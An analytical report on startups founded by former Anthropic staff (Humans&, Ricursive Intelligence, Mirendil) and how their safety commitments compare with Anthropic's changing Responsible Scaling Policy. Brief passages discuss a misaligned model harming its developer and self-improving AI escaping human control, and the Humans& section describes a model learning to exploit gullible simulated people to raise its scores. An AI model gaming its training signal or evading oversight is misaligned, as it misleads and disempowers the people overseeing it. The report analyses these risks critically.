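# Companies founded by former Anthropic staff, 2023–2026

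## Who counts as a former Anthropic founder, and what counts as a safety commitment

Since 2023, former staff of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, have founded or co-founded several AI companies. The main ones are Humans&, Ricursive Intelligence and Mirendil. AIUC and Thinking Machines Lab also have former Anthropic staff among their founders, though the connection is looser. Anthropic describes safety as the reason it exists. Its former staff know its safety practices from the inside, and can keep or drop them at their own companies.

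Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* (Pasricha) reports that headcount grew from 85 to 300 in one year, and *Anthropic* (Palazzolo, 2026), an organisation chart in The Information, dates the figure of 300 to December 2023. These early numbers are rough, since a Fortune profile gives fewer than 200 in late 2023. Palazzolo counted around 3,000 employees by May 2026, and *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) reports 5,300 when the company listed on the stock market that November. Most people who have ever worked at Anthropic therefore joined after 2023, and anyone who left in 2023 left a company of a few hundred people at most.

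### The rule of inclusion

In this report, a former Anthropic founder is anyone who was an Anthropic employee and then founded or co-founded a company between 2023 and 2026, regardless of seniority or length of employment. The definition excludes Anthropic's own seven co-founders and people who only advised or invested in a new company.

The definition includes two kinds of founder with a weaker link to Anthropic. Some held other jobs in between. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini worked elsewhere after Anthropic and before Ricursive Intelligence, so a later employer may have influenced what they brought to their company as much as Anthropic did. Others stayed only months, like John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who spent about five months at Anthropic before Thinking Machines Lab. A maximum gap or a minimum stay could exclude these founders, but any cut-off would be arbitrary. It seems better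 to include them and give them less weight as evidence of Anthropic's influence.

The sample also leans towards companies that raised large sums and that journalists wrote about. Several are what the press calls neolabs, new and heavily funded companies that do AI research before they have much of a product. A former engineer who started a four-person consultancy has probably left no public trace, and may think differently about safety. So we would learn little about former staff in general by counting how many of these companies have published a safety policy. The group may also grow quickly, since some staff will presumably start companies after selling stock. Fore puts the average employee's holding at about $44 million at the listing price, and staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% after the 2026 results.

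### Four kinds of commitment

A safety commitment is a company's public promise about how it will limit harm from its AI. Anthropic has made such promises through its legal form, a written policy, the tests it reports and its leaders' statements about the company's purpose. Some of these are much harder to back out of than others.

The legal form is the hardest commitment to undo. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Directors must balance this purpose against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The filing's summary of this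 duty does not rank the three, which leaves directors a lot of discretion in weighing them.

Anthropic added a second mechanism, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they hold a special class of stock that generally lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. Just before the listing, Anthropic planned to issue one special share to a company controlled by its seven co-founders, carrying 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trust is still more useful than public benefit corporation status for comparing startups, because letting outsiders with no stake choose most of the board is a much larger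 concession than adding a few lines to a charter.

Anthropic's written policy is the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP, which links the dangerous abilities of its models to safeguards. Anthropic can rewrite it whenever its board agrees, so it binds less than a charter does, but people can check the company's conduct against it. For instance, the policy set an interval and a method for evaluations, and when Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy, it admitted that it had finished one round three days late and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal in each case.

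In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises not to hold former employees to non-disparagement terms that could discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly. Former employees are therefore free to criticise Anthropic on safety, but they are not obliged to explain why they left.

Anthropic reports safety tests mainly in system cards, which it publishes with its models and which also cover the models' abilities and risks. Since 2026 it has also published Risk Reports, which cover all its publicly deployed models together and which it promises every three to six months. The table of contents of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a chain of eight claims about whether a misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company, each with its supporting argument, followed by a section on how the reasoning might fail. The company also grades itself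 against public goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* has an entry for an automated method of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters, with a target date of January 1, 2027 and a completion date of October 6, 2026. All of this reporting requires a model to test, so a company that has released nothing cannot be expected to have a system card.

Stated aims are the easiest safety commitments to make and the hardest to check. Anthropic's best-known one is the "Race to the Top", which its chief executive sets out again in a November 2026 post, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that a company that builds AI carefully can pull its competitors along, because they copy published safety methods and compete for the same recruits. He tells new hires to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic,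 and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. His example is about people joining Anthropic, but if safety practices travel with people, we would also expect to see some of them in companies started by people who leave. We can look into that prediction.

### What changed on pausing

Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on September 19, 2023 and has revised it at least eight times. The latest known version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. Most of the revisions were small. The exception was version 3.0, of February 24, 2026, and its biggest change was to Anthropic's promise to pause development if its safety measures fell behind.

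Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Version 2.0, of October 2024, made the testing rules more flexible but kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. That commitment still allowed some flexibility. Under version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, if a model turned out to need the stricter safeguards known as ASL-3 and Anthropic could not supply them at once, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

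When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. In the policy itself, Anthropic argues more specifically that the danger to the world depends on every developer. It reasons that if one careful company stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research, though it adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from the measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic says of these industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

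Anthropic still promises to delay in two scenarios, both of which depend on its competitors. In the first, Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, and it will delay until it matches their level of protection. For a model to count as "highly capable", it must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress must have roughly doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automated research. Anthropic itself judges whether either scenario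 applies, and concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure.

Outside those scenarios, the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing, and since version 3.1 its policy has explicitly left it free to pause. This is a much weaker commitment than the one it made in 2023. The argument for the change is serious, but almost any developer could make it. If a leading developer cannot promise to stop alone because others would continue, a startup with a small market share has an even stronger case for saying the same.

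*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's post announcing that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. The delay was mainly to better protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, CNN reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

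Amodei presents these steps as voluntary, and nothing in his account suggests that the RSP's delay scenarios forced them. They also went further than Mowshowitz had expected a month earlier, when he took the share filing to mean that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators with employee-like access but would not slow down on its own. The post also argues for legislation, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes it as the sequel to a September essay that called for a slowdown. The post's five proposed principles include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI helps to build better AI. But Mowshowitz reads the share filing as making that loop the core of Anthropic's business plan, which complicates any comparison with former staff who work on it elsewhere.

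Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written for the AI Futures Project, welcomes Amodei's post as a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to allow time for that agreement, while Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable. They disagree largely about how soon anyone will know how to align very capable systems, and a six-week delay does little to settle that question.

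### Which promise applies to whom

Because the promise moved, the fair yardstick for each founder is what Anthropic had promised while that person worked there.

| Time at Anthropic | RSP version | Promise on pausing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before September 19, 2023 | None | None under an RSP |
| September 2023 to October 2024 | 1.0 | Pause if safeguards are not ready before the next capability level |
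| October 2024 to February 2026 | 2.0 to 2.2 | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards; version 2.2 allowed interim measures |
| From February 24, 2026 | 3.0 onwards | Delay in two scenarios that depend on competitors; otherwise at Anthropic's discretion |

Measuring everyone against Anthropic's current policy would fault a person who left in 2024 for not copying Risk Reports, which did not exist yet. It could also credit or blame a founder for abandoning the old pause commitment when Anthropic had abandoned it too. Using the policy in force when each founder left avoids these mistakes, but it overlooks what founders could have adopted later. Someone who left in 2024 and released a model in 2026 could have borrowed from all of Anthropic's later documents. The policy at departure is therefore better for judging what founders took with them than for judging what their companies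 ought to do now.

### What the law asks of a small developer

GovAI notes that company frameworks like the RSP became a foundation for regulation, including California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. Both laws target developers of the largest models.

Under SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, a "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose foundation model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. Other frontier developers have lighter duties, mainly to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Money raised from investors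 doesn't count as revenue, so a neolab with billions in funding but little revenue is not a large frontier developer, however much computing it buys.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has no revenue test for these models, and its computing threshold is ten times lower. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which put it in the "systemic risk" category. The European Commission can also place models below that threshold in the category. Providers of models in the category must evaluate them, reduce their systemic risks and report serious incidents. Providers of other general-purpose models mostly have to supply documentation, with some exemptions for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

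In a footnote to its RSP, Anthropic asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary compliance work. A young company that has trained no model near these thresholds has no legal duty to publish a catastrophic-risk framework, so if it publishes one, its founders chose to.

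## Humans&amp;: AI meant to help people work together

Andi Peng was a research scientist at Anthropic, where she worked on reinforcement learning and post-training for the Claude models from 3.5 to 4.5. Post-training is the training a model gets after its initial training on text, and it shapes how the model behaves. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and is adjusted towards whatever scores well. Peng now thinks AI companies are getting this part of model-building wrong. She left Anthropic to co-found Humans&, which wants to train models that help people work with each other.

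A company profile titled *Humans&* (2026) credits Peng with leading Claude 3.5 and 4.5. This probably overstates her role. telecomlive's *An AI startup says it wants to empower workers, not replace them*, which carries the opening of a New York Times interview, describes her as part of a team that worked on keeping Anthropic's technology honest and protecting its users' mental health.

According to telecomlive, Peng came to think that a larger problem was that Anthropic, like many of its competitors, was trying to build technology that would systematically replace people at work. She was also uneasy about the company's emphasis on models that work alone for hours. Both complaints are about work, whereas Anthropic's RSP is about catastrophic risk, so someone could believe Anthropic had kept every promise in the RSP and still leave for Peng's reasons.

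*Humans&*, a page by the investor Scale Venture Partners, names four co-founders besides Peng: Georges Harik, Eric Zelikman, Yuchen He and Noah Goodman. According to the page, Harik was Google's seventh employee, and Zelikman and Yuchen He worked on the Grok chatbot at xAI. Goodman is a Stanford professor who studies how people reason and use language. Peng is the only one of the five founders from Anthropic, so not everything the company does can be attributed to Peng's time there.

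Scale Venture Partners first invested in October 2025. In January 2026 Humans& raised $480 million at a valuation of $4.48 billion in a seed round, normally a startup's first and smallest. The investors, who included Nvidia, Jeff Bezos, Google's venture arm GV and Emerson Collective, together bought roughly a tenth of the company. At that price they will need it to become very large. That could conflict with Peng's aims, because employers may pay more readily for software that saves wages than for software that makes a team work better.

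### The argument against training for autonomy

Peng argues that AI labs reward their models for autonomy, that autonomous models push people out of work, and that only a different kind of training will change this.

Labs have a practical reason to reward autonomy. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts and a quick way to score each one. Programming tasks offer both, since a computer can test the finished code without human input. Involving a person would slow down each attempt, and that person might respond differently each time. The easiest way to train a model therefore leaves people out, so the model gets little practice at finding out what somebody wants.

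Still, this is a tendency, not all that labs do. They also train models on people's judgments of the models' answers, and Peng's own team at Anthropic worked on honesty and mental health. It is also not entirely clear what the company objects to. Scale Venture Partners contrasts its approach with "optimizing for single-turn task completion", which sounds quite unlike a model that works alone for hours. In both cases, though, the user speaks once, at the beginning, and then waits for a result.

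It is less certain that autonomy leads to lost jobs. In *Building pro-worker AI*, the economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) accept that AI has a substantial capacity to displace workers, but argue that it could also make people better at their existing tasks and help them take on new ones. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. By that definition, the number of hours a model works alone is little evidence of whether it is pro-worker. A model that checks a scientist's calculations overnight, for example, might make the scientist's judgment more valuable.

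AI designed to help people work together could still displace some workers. According to Scale Venture Partners, Humans& trains its models to help users clarify their intentions, propose plans, negotiate tradeoffs and keep track of context. Project managers do much of this work. A model that did it very well could make an engineer's skills more valuable and a coordinator's less so, and an employer who found that five people could now do the work of eight might cut three jobs.

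According to its investors, the company's answer is that AI should strengthen the ties between people. Felicis, another investor, describes a plan for new models and new ways of using them, alone and together, "with co-creation at the center". This is a reason to expect a different product, but a much weaker reason to expect different hiring decisions, because the company's customers will make those.

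The claim that only different training will help is hard to defend without a direct comparison, in which the same starting model gets either good instructions or the new training and then works with the same people. One could instead build a product around an existing model and have it stop at set points to consult people, or simply instruct the model to ask more questions. Humans& is betting that this won't be enough, and Felicis says that Humans& is widening the scope of reinforcement learning. The bet has some merit, because knowing when a question is worth a colleague's time is a skill, and a model that has only been rewarded for finishing alone may ask too often or about the wrong things.

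### Ampersand

Humans& applied its approach in Ampersand, a model from October 2026. The company trained it in long simulations with simulated people, using its own Persimmon system as part of the training. Ampersand reportedly started from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Scale Venture Partners refers to training models "from the ground up", which is hard to reconcile with that report unless the phrase covers only the later stages of training.

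Starting from someone else's model is a sensible way to save money and fits Peng's background in post-training, but it weakens the broader version of the company's argument. If Humans& can turn an existing model into a good collaborator, other labs' training methods do less lasting damage than one might have feared.

The length of the simulations matters because many of the problems caused by poor collaboration appear late. A model that starts work without checking what the user meant looks efficient for the first few messages, until somebody has to redo the work. A simulation long enough to include that rework can penalize the model for not asking. The drawback is that a single score at the end of a long conversation makes it hard to tell which of the model's messages helped, so training needs many more conversations.

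Ampersand also learns to choose between speaking and staying silent in a group. An ordinary chatbot never faces this choice, because every message it receives is addressed to it. In a group, most messages are meant for someone else. Ideally the model would speak only if

E[V | speak] − E[V | stay silent] > c

where V is how well things turn out for the group, E is the model's expectation, and c is the cost of interrupting. This is a way of stating the problem, and Humans& need not use any such formula. It does show where the difficulty lies. The value of a useful remark often shows up in the finished work, while the cost of an interruption is mostly irritation and lost concentration, which a simulation can easily leave out. If the simulated people put up with interruptions more patiently than real ones do, the model will learn a value of c that is too low, and it will talk too much.

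In Ampersand's evaluation, the model gave people coaching they did not want. One possible explanation is that the simulated people were too patient. Another is that the starting model already tended to offer advice, as many chatbots do, and the new training failed to remove this habit. Testing GLM-5.3 in the same situations would help distinguish between these explanations.

Ampersand also scored lower on Teamwork than Claude Fable, a general-purpose model from Anthropic. This is awkward for Humans&, since Teamwork is close to the quality the company exists to improve, and Peng had objected to Anthropic's emphasis on autonomy. The result suggests that a strong general model can learn to work well with others without training designed mainly for that purpose. However, Claude Fable also had a different starting point and a far richer developer, so Ampersand could have improved a great deal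 on GLM-5.3 and still scored lower. The result is evidence against the claim that collaboration-focused training is necessary, but it doesn't show whether such training helps.

### What simulated people can and cannot show

Humans& has good reasons to use simulated people. Reinforcement learning requires more conversations than the company could pay real teams to have, and early versions of a model might treat those teams badly. But it is unclear how closely the simulated people resemble real ones.

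Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* describes an experiment that provides some of the best evidence. Researchers interviewed more than 1,000 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions as each person would. The model matched people's answers 85% as accurately as they matched their own when asked again. The share of answers it got right is lower than 85%, because people don't always repeat their own answers. If they repeat 80% of them, for instance, a simulation with that score gets 68% right (0.85 × 0.80).

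The result is impressive for surveys but transfers only loosely to teamwork. Unlike a survey answer, each reply in a conversation depends on the one before, so small errors can build up. Language models playing a person also tend to drift out of character and contradict themselves, although further training can reduce this. Each Stanford simulation drew on a long interview with a particular person, and a company that needs many simulated colleagues may not have such interviews. Stanford HAI itself says that such agents are still some way from reliable use.

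Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it reinforces whatever scores well. If the simulated people are too easily persuaded or too fond of praise, for example, the model will learn to exploit that. Its scores will rise, and a test that uses the same kind of simulated people will not expose the flaw.

Other questions cannot be tested with simulated people, who have no jobs to lose and no manager who might cut the team. Simulations cannot show whether colleagues still talk to each other after six months with an AI in the group, or whether they come to route everything through it. Since Peng's argument is about what AI does to people at work, the most direct evidence would come from a long trial in real workplaces, with comparable teams that use an ordinary assistant.

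### Boba and Ampersand Tutor

Humans& also has an assistant called Boba, and it uses messages for training. Real messages could correct some of the faults of simulated ones, since real users get bored, change their minds and ignore advice. They also create a more serious privacy problem for Humans& than for most AI companies. Someone talking to a chatbot alone can decide whether to accept the terms, but in a group, one member may bring in the assistant while the others write most of the messages. A company that makes models for groups therefore needs rules about whose consent counts and what happens to the messages of someone who later objects.

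With Ampersand Tutor, the company moves into teaching, where an AI has to judge differently when to speak. Students generally want coaching, so coaching that annoys a team of colleagues may be useful from a tutor. But a tutor that steps in too early keeps the student from working the problem out. The student may also rate the lesson highly because the tutor stepped in, which makes satisfaction a poor training signal. A better measure would be what students can later do without the tutor.

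### Which commitments Humans& has made

Peng left before Anthropic weakened its promise on pausing. We found no version of the older, stricter promise from Humans&, nor any written policy like the RSP, though the company may have unpublished internal rules. Such a policy would be simpler in one respect because Humans& starts from GLM-5.3, which anyone can already download, so the company adds to the danger mainly through whatever its own training and products make newly possible. For a model that takes part in group conversations, the more likely harms are manipulation, breaches of confidence and too much reliance on the model, and a policy copied from Anthropic's would do little about these.

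We found no charter or other public document that establishes whether Humans& is a public benefit corporation, or whether anyone without a financial stake helps choose its board. This is the most important gap in the record because the company's purpose may well conflict with its investors' interests one day, for example if customers ask for a version of Ampersand that does the whole job alone. A charter that named the purpose would give directors at least some protection if they refused to build it.

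The company's record on testing is better. Ampersand's evaluation includes a fault in the model's behaviour and a loss to a competitor on a central measure, both useful to anyone deciding whether to add it to a team. But these findings are mostly about how well the product works. We found no system card covering, for instance, whether Ampersand can manipulate people in a group or whether it repeats to one member what another told it in private.

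Humans& has gone furthest in its stated aims. Peng says the company exists to avoid replacing workers, but it has set no number or test for that aim. It could provide one by reporting how the size of its customers' teams changes after they adopt its products.

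## Ricursive Intelligence and Mirendil: AI that helps improve AI

Ricursive Intelligence and Mirendil both want to speed up recursive self-improvement. Ricursive wants AI to design better chips. Developers can then train better AI on those chips, and that AI can design the next ones. Mirendil works on AI research, using AI agents that write training code, run experiments and diagnose failures so that a few people can do what used to take a large lab.

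The hardware loop would probably be much slower than the software loop. Even if AI could design a chip in a day, a factory would still need months to make it, while a better training method can be used in the next training run almost immediately, on existing computers. The hardware loop is also easier to monitor from outside, because only a few companies can manufacture advanced chips. The two loops can reinforce each other, since an automated researcher with better chips can run more experiments.

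### Ricursive's founders

Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini led the development of AlphaChip, an AI system for laying out chips, at Google. They then moved to Anthropic. Both co-wrote *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's December 2022 paper on using AI feedback to train a model to be harmless, so they had joined by then. They later returned to Google, and Mirhoseini also became a professor at Stanford. In *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*, Peddie writes that they left Google in 2025 to found Ricursive, and does not mention Anthropic.

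Neither founder says why or when they left Anthropic in *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, a podcast interview by Sequoia Capital, their first investor. The departure date matters because Anthropic had no Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) before September 2023.

Mirhoseini says they started the company because AI methods, synthetic data and large-scale computing had all become ready to take on chip design from end to end. She was describing 2025, when they were at Google, so this doesn't explain why they left Anthropic.

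Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* puts the average cost of designing a 3-nanometre chip at $600–650 million. Human labour makes up roughly 50–70% of that, or at least $300 million per design. Ricursive's founders want customers to order custom chips without employing a design team, which they call going "designless". By January 2026 the company had raised $335 million at a $4 billion valuation and had fewer than ten employees, according to Peddie.

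### How AlphaChip places a chip's components

AlphaChip handles floorplanning, the step of chip design in which engineers decide where each component goes on the silicon. A single block of a chip can have millions of components. The largest, called macros, are mostly memory, and tiny logic cells surround them. Good placement keeps the wires short, which saves power and helps signals arrive on time.

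The method uses reinforcement learning, and the team set it out in a 2021 paper in Nature:

1. A neural network takes in the block as a graph, in which the components are points and the wires are the links between them.
2. The network assigns a probability to each free square of a grid, and the system uses these probabilities to place the first macro. It repeats this until it has placed every macro.
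3. A conventional program fills in the logic cells.
4. The system scores the finished layout and adjusts the network so that choices leading to good scores become more likely. Then it starts again.

The score comes only at the end, and has roughly this form:

score = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density)

Congestion measures how many wires need the same space, density measures how tightly the components are packed, and λ and γ set how much each counts. The system estimates wire length from the smallest rectangle that contains the components a wire connects. For components at (0,0), (3,1) and (2,4), the rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 3 + 4 = 7.

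Such estimates are quick to compute, but when Goldie and Mirhoseini showed their first wire-length results to the team behind the TPU, Google's own AI chip, the engineers were "kind of angry". They wanted results for the final routed wires, timing violations, power and area. The two groups then developed better estimates together and used a commercial design tool to check that good scores led to good chips.

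Google also trained AlphaChip on earlier blocks before giving it a new one. This was the main novelty, since most older placement programs start from scratch each time. Some of the resulting layouts were curved or donut-shaped, forms that human designers had considered too complicated or risky to try.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested Google's public code in 2023 and found that older methods often did as well or better. One of these methods was simulated annealing, which shuffles components around and mostly keeps the changes that help. Igor Markov, another chip design researcher, argued in 2024 that the Nature paper left out information that outsiders needed to check its results.

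Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They objected that the San Diego team had skipped the training on earlier blocks, used a twentieth as many machines to collect experience and half as many GPUs, stopped before the system had finished learning, and chosen test chips unlike modern ones.

The first objection seems to me the strongest, because testing AlphaChip without pre-training removes what is supposed to make it better. But the critics had a reasonable excuse, since Google had not yet released a pre-trained version. It released one in September 2024, though the TPU blocks used to train it remain private.

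The founders' other evidence is that Google's engineers kept choosing AlphaChip's layouts. Each engineer or team was responsible for a block and would take the blame if it failed, and Goldie says they accepted a layout only if it was better on every metric. According to Sequoia Capital's interview, AlphaChip contributed to four generations of TPU, and Goldie says it covered more of the chip each time. This is good evidence that the system was useful at Google, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning beats the best alternative given the same computing power, which the critics dispute.

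In the same interview, the founders attributed the hostility largely to the "bitter lesson", the idea that general methods that scale with data and computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. Goldie had expected objections from the engineers whose jobs were at risk, and was surprised that they came from people who had developed the earlier methods. The founders' explanation may well account for the tone of the dispute, but it doesn't address any of the technical points.

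If floorplanning takes three months of a 30-month project, even an instant floorplan saves only a tenth of the time, so Ricursive needs to automate the other steps whether or not AlphaChip beats simulated annealing. Much of that work involves writing and checking code, which a language model can help with.

### Ripple-65B Preview

Ricursive released such a model, Ripple-65B Preview, on November 4, 2026. It is a general-purpose variant of the private model behind the company's chip design platform. Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* reports a score of 80.52 on TerminalBench 2.1, which tests how well AI agents carry out coding tasks. That is the best result for an American open-weight model, narrowly ahead of the 80.1 scored by Reflection's Beam, which has almost eight times as many parameters. On other benchmarks, Ripple trails Inkling 2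 Small, another Western open model, according to Le Fil IA's *Ripple-65B Preview* (2026).

The company puts its entire research and development cost for Ripple at $32 million, a tenth of what it estimates Beam cost. The Beam estimate is rough because it is based on Reflection's reported commitment to spend $150 million a month on computing and Beam's eight-week training time. The company seems to assume that Reflection used all of that capacity for one model.

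We can estimate how much computing the first stage of Ripple's training took. Training usually needs about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word): two to make a prediction and four to learn from it. Ripple has 65 billion parameters and trained on 12 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (65 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

This is a little under half of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and about a twentieth of the 10²⁶ in California's SB 53.

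Later training adds to the total, but reinforcement learning very probably did not take Ripple past the EU's compute threshold. Ricursive used 1.4 million rollouts, which are complete attempts at a task. If generating a token and learning from it takes about eight operations per parameter, the average rollout would have needed about 7 million tokens to reach the threshold, and Ripple can handle at most 1 million at a time. Fine-tuning and generating synthetic data would add an unknown amount.

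The $32 million budget alone rules out reaching California's threshold, but not the EU's. An Nvidia H100 chip, running at the 40% efficiency that Ricursive reports, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At $2 an hour per chip, the full budget would buy about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

Each time someone finds a more efficient training recipe, more capable models can be trained without reaching a threshold fixed in operations. Ricursive says that its improved recipe needs up to 16 times less computing than its starting point, the recipe for the open model Olmo 3, to reach similar performance on code. The company measured this on much smaller models than Ripple. If the same saving held for Ripple, the Olmo 3 recipe would have needed about 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations for similar results, well above the EU's threshold and close to California's.

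Ripple's Apache 2.0 licence allows anyone to use, modify and redistribute the model, including commercially. TrustList's *Ripple-65B Preview* (2026) lists the weights as available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Ricursive cannot take the weights back once people have downloaded them, so most of its options for limiting misuse come before release. Ripple probably adds only modest danger, since Beam is also open and almost as good at these tasks. But Ripple is small enough to run on a desktop machine, so it makes this level of ability available to people who could not run Beam.

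### Mirendil

Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta met at Google in 2019 and moved to Anthropic in late 2024. They left in December 2025, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Anthropic researchers raise $200M for self-improving AI* (2026) and The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research*, or in January, according to Wright's *Don’t Be Afraid of Self-Improving AI, Says a16z-Backed Startup Mirendil* (2026). Either way, they left before Anthropic weakened its promise on pausing.

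Their jobs at Anthropic were close to what Mirendil now does. Neyshabur co-led a team that aimed to build an AI scientist, and Mehta started and led an effort to automate AI research, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026). Mehta also built the first version of Anthropic's internal platform for AI research, at times working alone. Mirendil plans to offer outsiders what Anthropic kept for itself, but none of these reports gives either founder's reason for leaving.

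In June 2026, before it had a product, Mirendil announced a $200 million seed round at a $1 billion valuation, led by Andreessen Horowitz and Kleiner Perkins. On November 12 it raised another $1 billion, reportedly at a $5 billion valuation, with Google among the investors.

Mirendil (2026) reports that one researcher, working with AI agents, trained a coding model called Mirendil-Base from scratch in three and a half months for less than $10 million in computing. The agents wrote more than 99% of the code, while the researcher chose which ideas to pursue and which results to trust. The company compared five models on predicting code from seven outside projects, and Mirendil-Base came second to the Chinese model Kimi-K3.

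Fern is a further-trained version of Mirendil-Base that accepts up to 10 million tokens at once, enough for several days of an agent's logs. Mirendil's product for customers is Lor, a platform on which hundreds of agents can work in parallel for days. Users can follow and stop individual agents. Lor was still in invitation-only testing in mid-November, and access to Fern was "coming soon", according to EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026).

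Mirendil's team stressed that Mirendil-Base is not a fully autonomous self-improving system, according to *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese site DoNews. The team was also training two larger versions, one of them 80% complete.

### The argument over wider access

The case for Mirendil starts from the fact that the leading labs already use AI to build AI. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code, but Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its tools to build competing services. Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal that this is standard among model providers and helps keep frontier AI from foreign adversaries. *Investing in Mirendil*, by the investor Andreessen Horowitz, adds that the labs have little economic incentive to share their research platforms with competitors, and that Anthropic's Fable 5 blocked advanced AI research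 as well as bioweapons and cyberattacks.

Mirendil argues that scientists lose out as a result, because a group that wants its own AI for chemistry or drug discovery must first become a frontier AI lab. Neyshabur wants a university biology lab to be able to build a model of how drugs act on their targets without hiring a machine-learning team, and gives predicting a person's risk of Alzheimer's as another use. One could also argue that if automated research compounds, the few companies that have it will gain power by pulling further ahead of everyone else, including anyone who might check their work.

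The objection is that self-improvement is dangerous and that more users mean more danger. Anthropic has warned that a model rewriting its own code without oversight could escape human control. One careless user might be enough to cause serious harm. Wide access also makes a slowdown harder to organise. Wright notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have called for an international body to monitor self-improving AI and enforce a slowdown if necessary. Such a body could monitor five companies much more easily than five thousand.

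Mirendil's founders reply that self-improvement is the "shortest path" to faster science, and that people can supervise it and so need not avoid it.

I think the worry about self-improvement depends largely on what the customers build. A model that predicts Alzheimer's risk does not design its successor, so the biology lab gets most of the benefit that Neyshabur describes without any self-improving loop. The worry applies far more to general-purpose coding and research models, which can help build the next model. But Mirendil's ambitions extend beyond narrow science. In *Mirendil*, written for Kleiner Perkins, Hamid (2026) expects the lab that automates AI research to build something that can keep improving itself "toward any goal you point it at".

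Mirendil-Base is evidence for both sides. If one researcher can train a competitive coding model for under $10 million, access to Lor could open up this kind of work to many groups, some of which will be careless. But that researcher presumably knew a lot about training models. A biologist may lack the skills to choose between ideas and spot misleading results, so the project doesn't show that Lor would work as well for the customers Neyshabur has in mind, or for people who want to misuse it.

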